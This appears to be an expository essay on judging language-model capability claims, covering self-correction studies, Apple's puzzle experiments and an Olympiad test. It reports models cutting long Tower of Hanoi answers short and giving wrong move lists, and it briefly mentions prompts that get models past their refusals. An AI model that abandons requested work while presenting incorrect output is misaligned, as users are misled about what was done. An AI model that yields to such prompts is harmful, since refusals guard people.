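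Schwarz calls an ability *effective* if doing the act in any way is enough, and *transparent* if the person must do it as the result of a decision that gives her good reason to expect that she will do it, assuming it is in her power. Maisy has the effective ability to open the safe but not the transparent one. The distinction blocks Kenny's argument at step 3. In some permitted world the person transparently picks a card that is red or black, since her decision to draw gives her good reason to expect a red or black card. It doesn't follow that she transparently picks a red card or transparently picks a black one.

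Schwarz doesn't think ability always requires reliable success. Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in under ten seconds, but only under fairly special conditions, not straight after a meal or on board a plane. Schwarz also imagines a time traveller who tells a hopeless darts player that she will hit the bullseye if she throws the next dart. Arguably she can then hit it, even in the transparent sense, although she is no better at darts than before.

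### A causal requirement

Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* also keeps Kratzer's condition but adds a *presupposition*, something a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Ben doesn't know that Clem won" takes for granted that Clem won. According to Santorio, "S can A" takes for granted that in every permitted world where S does A, some state of S is causally sufficient for S to do A, given suitable background circumstances. An expert's intention to hit the target with a dart is sufficient if nobody pushes her and no gust of wind catches the dart. A beginner's intention isn't sufficient, because whether he hits the target also depends on chance.

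If the presupposition fails, the sentence is neither true nor false. Santorio gives a darts version of Kenny's second case, in which Clem reliably hits the board but can't control where. Her intention to throw is sufficient for hitting the top or the bottom of the board, so she can do that. It isn't sufficient for hitting the top, so "Clem is able to hit the top part" has no truth value. Similarly, Santorio finds it odd to say that someone with a ticket in a fair lottery is able to win, or that she is unable to win.

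This account doesn't require the subject to be an agent. It applies to steel that is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons and to coal that is able to burn without smoke. This breadth makes the account attractive for language models, but random sampling causes a difficulty. If a model solves a problem on nine runs out of ten, its weights and the prompt are not strictly sufficient for a correct answer. Treating the random draw as part of the background circumstances would let any model that got a lucky draw satisfy the requirement. It seems better to ask how often the model succeeds.

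### What a fact has to be compatible with

In all these repairs, what an agent can do still depends in some way on which facts are held fixed. Schwarz and Santorio keep this dependence as it is and add a further condition. Mandelkern and colleagues let context determine which actions are available and which circumstances are normal. They show that their account can be rewritten in Kratzer's framework, but they prefer not to do so because the ordering source it needs is very artificial.

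Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects to Lewis's principle itself. He takes "compossible" to mean logically compatible, and gives three counterexamples. He has never learned Finnish, but it would not be a logical contradiction for him to speak it anyway. It would also not be a contradiction for an ape to speak it with an ape's larynx and nervous system. Finally, his speaking Finnish is logically compatible with Donald Trump's being President, so the principle implies that he can speak Finnish relative to that fact, which he finds absurd.

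The natural reply to the first two examples is that speakers also hold the laws of nature fixed. Given those laws, an ape's larynx and nervous system prevent it from speaking Finnish. The laws don't quite rule it out for the man who never had lessons, because he might by an extraordinary fluke produce sounds that were good Finnish. This is Kenny's first objection again, and any of the repairs above would deal with it. A defender of Lewis can accept the result in the third example. Trump's being President doesn't prevent Garrett from speaking Finnish. The result sounds absurd because nobody who asks about his Finnish holds only that fact fixed.

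Garrett thinks that, given the objections, we must either keep the relativity to facts and find a better condition or give up the relativity. James Van Cleve, whom he quotes, seems to prefer giving it up. Van Cleve complains that if a crocodile is menacing a man, Lewis can say only that the man can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others. Van Cleve argues that there is an answer once we hold fixed everything about the man's position and speed and the crocodile's, and that this is the answer the man cares about. Lewis was not content with his principle either. In notes that became known after his death, he proposed that a person is able to do something if there are no obstacles to her doing it, where an obstacle is something that would stop her and would still be there if things were slightly different.

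### Models that are right by luck or from memory

Harding and Sharadin show that the same problems arise for language models. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could give any answer that a language model could give. If success in one permitted world were enough for "can", UNIFORM could prove theorems and diagnose illnesses. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about one in 10⁴⁷.

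The orthodox analysis avoids this by requiring reliable success, as the schema's reliability threshold does. But the threshold is not enough if the permitted set-ups include unlimited sampling. If "57" is a single token, a program could find the answer to 23 + 34 nine times out of ten by drawing about 115,000 answers from UNIFORM and using a calculator to pick out the right one, but the calculator would be doing the arithmetic. A capability claim that allows repeated sampling therefore needs a limit on the number of samples and should specify what selects the answer.

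Harding and Sharadin think the orthodox analysis is still too weak, because a model can succeed reliably at a task by doing something else. They imagine a user who tells a model, "Whatever I ask, output 57", and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, and would do so every time it was asked for that sum. In a second version, the user tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. The model has not shown that it can add in either case.

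Testing the model on other sums reveals both cases. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, only 38 add up to 57, so a model that always answers 57 is right on about 0.5% of them. A model that picks at random from the whole numbers 50 to 60 does about equally badly, since it has no chance on most pairs and a one in eleven chance on the rest. The first model scores 100% on the original question, so no reliability threshold would have excluded it there. It fails only when the task is to add two-digit numbers in general and the test includes a fair range of them.

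More test items don't always help. Kevin, the judge of Ming vases, might get every vase right because he has seen them all before with their labels. Or he might sort them by condition, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin compare the second possibility with a real case that McCoy and colleagues reported in 2019. The language model BERT did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. By that rule, "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer thanked the judge". When McCoy and colleagues wrote items on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

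To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional analysis on which, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and don't assume that models are agents. A model that follows the instruction to output 57 isn't trying to add, so its success is no evidence that it can add. The analysis also separates ability from willingness. Some prompts get models to answer questions that they normally refuse, and Harding and Sharadin take this to reveal a capability that the models had all along. There is reason for caution here, because people do say that the man who can't touch red sweets is unable to take one. Someone who holds a model's refusal training fixed might likewise say that the model can't help with a forbidden task.

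Testers cannot easily observe whether a model is trying, but they can *perturb* the items, changing them so that addition and its imitation would give different answers. They can replace 23 + 34 with 41 + 25, or give Kevin a well-preserved forgery. Harding and Sharadin insist that an ability and its imitation must give different results in some possible case. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, they would say that he can detect forgeries. By the same standard, a model that had memorised all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers would be able to add such numbers, though it might not be able to add three-digit ones.

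In the schema, the success rule has to deal with memorisation and shortcuts. It can require correct answers to perturbed versions of a question or, as Harding and Sharadin suggest, apply to the model's internal processing as well as its output. Like Schwarz's restriction on what counts as doing the act, the rule depends on what the speaker wants to know. Memorisation doesn't matter to someone who asks a model for the capital of Mongolia, but it should matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model can prove new theorems, if the proof was in its training data.

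## Whether language models can correct their own reasoning

In 2023 some researchers reported that language models improve their answers by criticising them, while others reported that models cannot correct their own reasoning. The two sides tested some of the same models on some of the same problems. They disagreed mostly because they gave the models different kinds of help, which they did not mention in their headline claims. Developers have since begun to train models to find and fix mistakes as they reason, which has also changed the question.

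### The reports of improvement

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and rewrites it using the feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The last two steps repeat up to four times. In one example, the first answer is a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that the program is slow and should use the formula N(N+1)/2, and the rewritten program does.

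Madaan and colleagues, whose paper is cited as evidence for self-correction, reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks and three models, but the gains were very uneven. GPT-4's score for writing replies in a conversation rose from 25.4 to 74.6. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, the models barely improved. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models rarely identified their mistakes in maths. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

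Shinn and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had a model write a note about what went wrong after each failed attempt and read its recent notes before trying again. They reported a gain of 20 points on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. But a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the model tried again only if they didn't match. The model was therefore given the information that its last answer was wrong, though not the correct answer.

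For programming, Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests and then ran its code on them. They reported 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with an earlier 80% for GPT-4.

### The same models without the answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied *intrinsic self-correction*, which they defined as a model revising its answer without outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and used the review to answer again. They allowed at most two rounds of this.

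In the first test, a program checked each answer against the correct one and ended the process as soon as the model was right. The second test removed the program, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After review, with the check | After one review, no check | After two reviews, no check |
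|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rose in every row with the check and in none without it. Some of the falls are too small to mean much. GPT-3.5's drop on HotpotQA, for example, is one question out of 100. Others are far too large to be chance. Llama 2's accuracy, which Huang and colleagues tested only without the check, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on 200 maths problems. They also tried three wordings of the feedback request with Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo. The wording affected how far accuracy fell, but none of the three raised it.

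The check matters so much because a second attempt can spoil a right answer as well as fix a wrong one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each happened when Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted a harder maths benchmark called MATH. The model got 52.6% of the problems right at first. On the second attempt it fixed 4.6% of all the problems and spoiled 15.8%, which left it at 41.4%. If a program had sent back only the wrong answers, the same revisions would have raised its score to 57.2%. With such a check, accuracy can't fall, however bad the model is at judging its own work. On multiple-choice questions, the check also helps a model that just switches to another option whenever it has to try again. This may partly explain why GPT-3.5 did so well on CommonSenseQA with the check and so badly without it.

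### How a survey sorted the conflicting results

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research and concludes that many papers did not define their research question precisely. It separates three questions: whether a model can improve on its best first answer by itself, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the result is better than what other methods achieve.

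Their survey classifies the HotpotQA result in *Reflexion* as unrealistic because it depends on knowing the correct answers, and a user who already knew them would have little need for the model.

Some feedback is available in practice even when nobody knows the correct answer. If a program crashes, for example, the error message gives the model new information it can use. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models can improve their answers when they have reliable feedback of this kind. They also identified tasks in which checking is so easy that a model needs no outside help. A model asked to name politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name on its list separately. But in general they found no convincing evidence that a model could improve its best first answer using only feedback it had been prompted to write. Models could usually revise an answer when given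 good feedback, but they were bad at producing it.

The survey also objected to weak first prompts. Madaan and colleagues asked models to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-correction raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt did not clearly require all the concepts, whereas the feedback step looked for missing ones. When they added the requirement to the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. Most of the original gain seems to have come from telling the model what the task was.

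In the schema for capability claims, knowing the correct answers and having outside feedback are differences in the permitted set-ups. The weak prompt instead affects the success rule, because a model corrects itself only if it improves on its first answer, and a poor first answer is easier to improve on.

Self-correction uses several responses where an ordinary answer uses one, so it should also be compared with other methods that use several. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to GSM8K problems. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses in all, accuracy was 83.0%, up from 76.7% for a single answer. But choosing the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

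The negative results had a weakness too. Kamoi and colleagues pointed out that most studies had used simple prompts to get feedback, so better prompts might have worked. They recommended that researchers try strong prompts before reporting that self-correction fails.

### Training a model to correct itself

None of the models discussed so far had been specially trained for the task. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to improve its answers on a second attempt. When they fine-tuned it on examples of its own successful corrections, accuracy still fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. They therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

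A model rewarded only for correct answers could earn a high reward by giving its best answer first and then hardly changing it. To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues trained the model in two stages. The first stage rewarded good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. The second rewarded both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The training used the correct answers, but in the final test nobody told the model whether its first answer was right.

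After training, the model got 60.0% of the MATH problems right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between this 4.4-point rise and the untrained model's 11.2-point fall, though it is easy to misread as a gain in accuracy. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where the second attempt did this fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

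How far the untrained model's accuracy fell also depended on the prompt. Kumar and colleagues had told the model there might be an error in its solution, which may have encouraged it to change right answers. When they used the Self-Refine method instead, accuracy still fell, but by only one percentage point, from 52.8% to 51.8%.

### Adding the word "Wait"

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models that leave a mistake uncorrected are unable to correct it or merely don't. Chat models receive text with markers that show which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. Tsui placed the same mistake, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the model's own reply. If a model corrects the mistake when it is marked as the user's, the model has the knowledge to correct it.

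Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as the percentage by which a model's accuracy drops when a mistake seems to be its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B can run with or without a reasoning mode. With the mode off, it reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases. Adding "Wait" with the mode still off raised this to 86.8%, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached with the mode on. The weights were the same in all three set-ups, so it would be misleading to say that this model couldn't correct the mistakes unless you also said how it was run.

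However, every item in this benchmark contains a mistake, so the figures can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, which was the main problem in the earlier experiments. Tsui also planted the mistakes, and the results were much more modest for mistakes that models had made themselves. When Tsui presented these as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower limit on how many of their own mistakes they knew enough to catch, because a different prompt might have led them to catch more.

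Training data probably explains much of the blind spot. In ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 and 170. Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections and reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on maths problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about maths. It could probably do the arithmetic already, since such brief training on other subjects is unlikely to have added that ability.

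### Where the question stands in 2026

*Reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024), are models that developers train to write long chains of reasoning before answering. They often correct themselves along the way. Tsui found that such models have a small or even negative blind spot, meaning that they recover from mistakes planted in their own output at least as well as from mistakes in the user's. Huang and colleagues tested a somewhat different ability by asking models to review completed answers. A model that is good at catching errors partway through a calculation may still be poor at finding them in a finished answer.

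Recent evidence about finished answers is less encouraging, though rather thin. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) describes unaided self-correction as still largely ineffective. It tested three models on 500 hard maths problems each and found that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors, while DeepSeek, a much more accurate model, fixed only 16.7%. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. But DeepSeek got 94% of the problems right, so it made only about 30 errors and must have fixed about five. With numbers that small, the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

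In the same paper, Claude detected only 10% of its errors but fixed 29% of them. Evidently, a second attempt can be right even when the model has not detected an error in the first. Some apparent self-correction may therefore just be the benefit of trying again.

It is unclear how the strongest models of 2026 would do on the 2023 test. The table shows the results for the main claims under different conditions.

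| Condition | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A program sends back only the wrong answers | Models improve by reflecting on failures (Shinn and colleagues) | Supported: GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K |
| No outside feedback, models of 2023 | Models cannot correct their reasoning (Huang and colleagues) | Supported for the prompts tested: GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K |
| No outside feedback, unclear first prompt | Models improve their writing by criticising it (Madaan and colleagues) | ChatGPT rose from 44% to 67% on including given concepts |
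| No outside feedback, clear first prompt | The same claim | Not supported on that task: GPT-3.5 fell from 81.8% to 75.1% |
| No outside feedback, after special training | A model can correct its reasoning (Kumar and colleagues) | Supported: Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 60.0% to 64.4% on MATH |
| "Wait" added after a planted mistake | Models can correct mistakes that they usually leave alone (Tsui) | Supported: Qwen3-14B rose from 11.7% to 86.8% |

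The claims of Shinn and colleagues and Huang and colleagues are compatible. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains from self-correction when it was known which answers were wrong, then showed that the gains disappeared without that knowledge. Like Huang and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues found no real benefit in maths when models criticised their own answers unaided.

Nobody seems to have withdrawn any of these claims, but two broader ones turned out to be false. One was that a 2023 model could generally improve its reasoning just by reviewing it. This failed on every benchmark Huang and colleagues tried. The other was that language models cannot correct their reasoning without outside feedback, however they are trained. The trained Gemini model is a counterexample. Huang and colleagues had not claimed this, since the "yet" in their title limited their claim to the models of the time,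 but anyone who repeated the title without that word was claiming it.

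## Whether reasoning models can solve long puzzles: Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely at simple puzzles once the puzzles are large enough. Critics replied within days that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that others needed very long answers, which the models cut short. The critics were right about the unsolvable puzzles, but in later experiments models still failed some puzzles when asked for shorter answers.

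### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles over maths benchmarks because they could make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules, and because models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. They used four:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another.
- Checker Jumping: make red and blue checkers in a row swap ends by sliding and jumping, without moving any of them backwards.
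- River Crossing: get actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, pairs of people or blocks. Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. None had tools. The models had to give the complete list of moves, which a program checked one by one. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made the attempt fail.

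On the smallest puzzles the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds. On the Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a complete algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

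### How long a Tower of Hanoi solution is

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs. The disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and have to end up on the third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can move only when all the others are out of the way on a single peg. Moving n disks therefore means moving n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the n − 1 disks on top of it. The minimum number of moves, M(n), is thus 2M(n − 1) + 1. M(1) is 1, so M(2) is 3, M(3) is 7, and in general M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

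*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple paper, says that a model needs about ten tokens to write down one move. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model finishes without a mistake if it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent.

| Disks | Minimum moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
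| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

A solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within Apple's limit, but one for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds it. No model could have written out the solution for 15 disks, even if it could work out every move.

Each move is easy to find. The player moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the remaining turns makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The smallest disk's direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. A tall tower therefore requires no more ingenuity than a short one, but the player must make many more moves in a row without a mistake.

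### The first replies

Alex Lawsen credited Claude Opus with writing most of his comment. The first version assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning. If so, 64,000 tokens run out at six or seven disks, close to where Apple's models failed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and the corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. The limit therefore can't explain failures at eight. Lawsen argued instead that the models choose to stop early. He cited an answer, from someone else's rerun of the test, that includes the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

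Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was sound. Apple had tested models on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and mathematicians had already shown that nobody can get that many pairs across in such a boat. The scoring program counted every attempt as a failure, so a model that correctly said there was no solution would have scored zero. Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any valid one, though the program accepted both.

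Finally, he asked four models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. One of the four was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had tested. He reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but gave no accuracy figures and admitted that he had run too few trials for proper statistics.

The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke and that it was full of errors. In his own account, quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen says he intended obvious satire. He realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about as bad. This is a good reason not to rely on his experiment, but it doesn't affect the objection to River Crossing, which rests on a published proof.

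Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, made a more serious case that the models had stopped by choice. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), he describes rerunning the Tower of Hanoi test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, then gave the correct algorithm and a wrong list of moves, with no working. Chan thought this explained why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, and saw it as good judgement rather than a limit on reasoning. If he is right, some of the failures at nine or more disks show only that the model did not attempt the task. But the models had already begun to fail at seven and eight disks.

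### Shorter answers and solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting where the last answer ended. This should have helped if the length of the answers had caused the failures. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and began to struggle at four disks. Most of these trials contained no illegal moves, but the two copies went back and forth without finishing.

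Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the puzzle's complexity caused the failure, not the length of the answer. Their result is evidence against length as the explanation, but occasional slips could still explain the failure. Splitting a solution into short answers doesn't by itself make each move more reliable. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of getting 255 moves right is about 8%, whether the model writes them in one answer or in fifty.

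In a test that used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because the boat has room for one pair to ferry the others over, one pair at a time, without any actor ever being apart from his agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings that repeat the same pattern. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. Evidently it could write out nearly 200 correct moves that followed a simple pattern, but could fail at a much smaller puzzle that lacked one.

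### The case for Apple's test

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version of the paper. They removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and argued that the remaining results supported the same conclusion.

Length doesn't explain many of these results well. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, and typically went wrong by about the fourth. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of puzzle, counts 2²ⁿ⁺¹ ways to place n pairs and the boat on the two banks. Three pairs give 128 arrangements, including many that break the rules, so a model with 64,000 tokens could have listed them all. However,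 Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model of the time, seems to have had little trouble with the solvable puzzles that use a two-person boat, as Apple's three-pair puzzle did.

Shojaee and colleagues also explained why they had not let the models write programs. A teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student can integrate, which an answer from software doesn't show. Standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a model that produces one may only be recalling it. On this view, the ability being tested is carrying out a known procedure without tools. The models' failure when given the algorithm in the prompt is then especially significant, because they no longer had to discover anything and still could not follow the steps. Shojaee and colleagues add that using tools well also requires following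 steps accurately, so a model that can't do this may make mistakes with tools too.

Chan replied that he almost certainly could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a program instead. That is a fair point about ten disks, but a careful person with a pencil could probably write out the 255 moves for eight, which the models in Apple's test mostly could not do.

The evidence that giving models an algorithm doesn't help is weaker than it looks for Checker Jumping. Critics had suggested that an algorithm made no difference on the Tower of Hanoi because the models already knew it, so Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping and got much the same result. But the algorithm they supplied was a trial-and-error search, which tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so following it is hardly less work than solving the puzzle without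 help.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025 Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. Their system repeats the same procedure for every move:

1. It gives the model the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move.
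2. It asks for one move and the position that results.
3. It throws away any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such responses are more likely to be wrong.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. It puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

Suppose the model gets each move right with probability p, and whenever it gets a given move wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the right one wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 99.9%. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand mistakes.

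The calculation assumes that every move has the same error rate, which was not quite true. One move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on even one move, more voting would have made that mistake more likely.

The experiment shows that a small model can carry out a single step of a known procedure very reliably, and its error rate per move did not rise noticeably as the number of disks grew. The rest of the success came from the system around the model, in which people chose the strategy and divided the task into single moves, and ordinary software counted the votes and passed each position on. In the schema for capability claims, one attempt here is the whole procedure, including its millions of calls to the model.

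No program told the model during the run whether a move was correct. In the self-correction experiments, by contrast, a program sent back only the wrong answers. Meyerson and colleagues used known answers beforehand to estimate the error rate and decide how large a voting lead to require, but all the votes came from the model. They say they tested execution, not insight, although the strategy they supplied is the one that models most often suggest themselves.

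Their system succeeded where Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed even with short answers. But they used a different model, asked for one move at a time, supplied a strategy and added voting, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change mattered.

### Slips or failed reasoning

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests whether small random errors are enough to explain the failures. It asks models for the first moves of a ten-disk solution, varying the number of moves requested. The disk labels are shuffled so that models can't rely on a memorised solution, and the prompt gives a rule for finding which disk to move. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, gives the disk's rank from smallest to largest. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased, in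 the way the paper's error model predicts. The paper takes this as evidence that the failures come from an accumulation of small errors rather than a breakdown in reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues had already tried to rule out a similar explanation. With ordinary sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. They also ran it at a temperature of zero, so that it always took the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This shows that random sampling was not the cause, but a model at temperature zero can still make mistakes, since its most probable token may be wrong.

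But a constant rate of slips does not fit Apple's results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake with ten disks often came around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it should have solved only about 73% of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but its accuracy on them was nearly perfect. It seems to have made more mistakes per move on taller towers. Perhaps it skipped the working on those, as Chan saw in his rerun, or lost track of the position in a long answer. *LEAD* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle to separate these kinds of error, by having models write down the move they choose and the position it leads to.

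### Which claims still conflict

Several claims that looked contradictory in 2025 are compatible. In a single answer without tools, the reasoning models that Apple tested could not reliably write out a ten-disk solution. At least one of them could apparently write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, but that is a different task with a different success rule, so it doesn't refute Apple's result. A smaller model could solve the 20-disk puzzle inside a system that prompted it for one move at a time and took votes, a set-up that Apple had excluded but Meyerson and colleagues permitted.

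Models also cannot get six pairs across the river in a boat that holds three, but this is impossible for anyone, so their failure is not evidence about their abilities.

Researchers still disagree about why models fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer easily fits within the output limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the failures to a weakness in reasoning about complex puzzles, while *A model of errors in transformers* attributes them to accumulated slips. More experiments could settle this, for example by adding voting to short answers without supplying a strategy.

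The suggestion of "fundamental barriers" is much broader than the results behind it, which come from a few models in a narrow range of set-ups and cannot show what further training or other prompts would achieve. The models tested by Apple and by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show the limits of 2026 models. Chan concedes that the models of his time could not write out all 32,767 moves for 15 disks, but denies that this shows an inability to reason.

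Chan has a different dispute with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. According to Chan, Marcus thinks a system with general intelligence should be able to write out the eight-disk solution reliably. Chan asks why anyone should judge the model without the code interpreter that chatbots usually come with. Neither position depends on how many disks a model can manage by itself, so running Apple's test again would not settle their dispute.

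## Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could win a medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 two teams gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). One found that the model fell well short of a bronze medal, and the other announced that it was capable of gold. Neither team changed the model's weights or let it use tools. They differed in how they obtained its answers, how many attempts they allowed and who marked the results.

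### The exam

The IMO is an annual contest for up to six school pupils from each country. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to work on three problems using only pen and paper. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. In 2025 a contestant needed 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025).

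The Olympiad awards marks for proofs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that a contestant who finds the right number without proving it gets at most one point.

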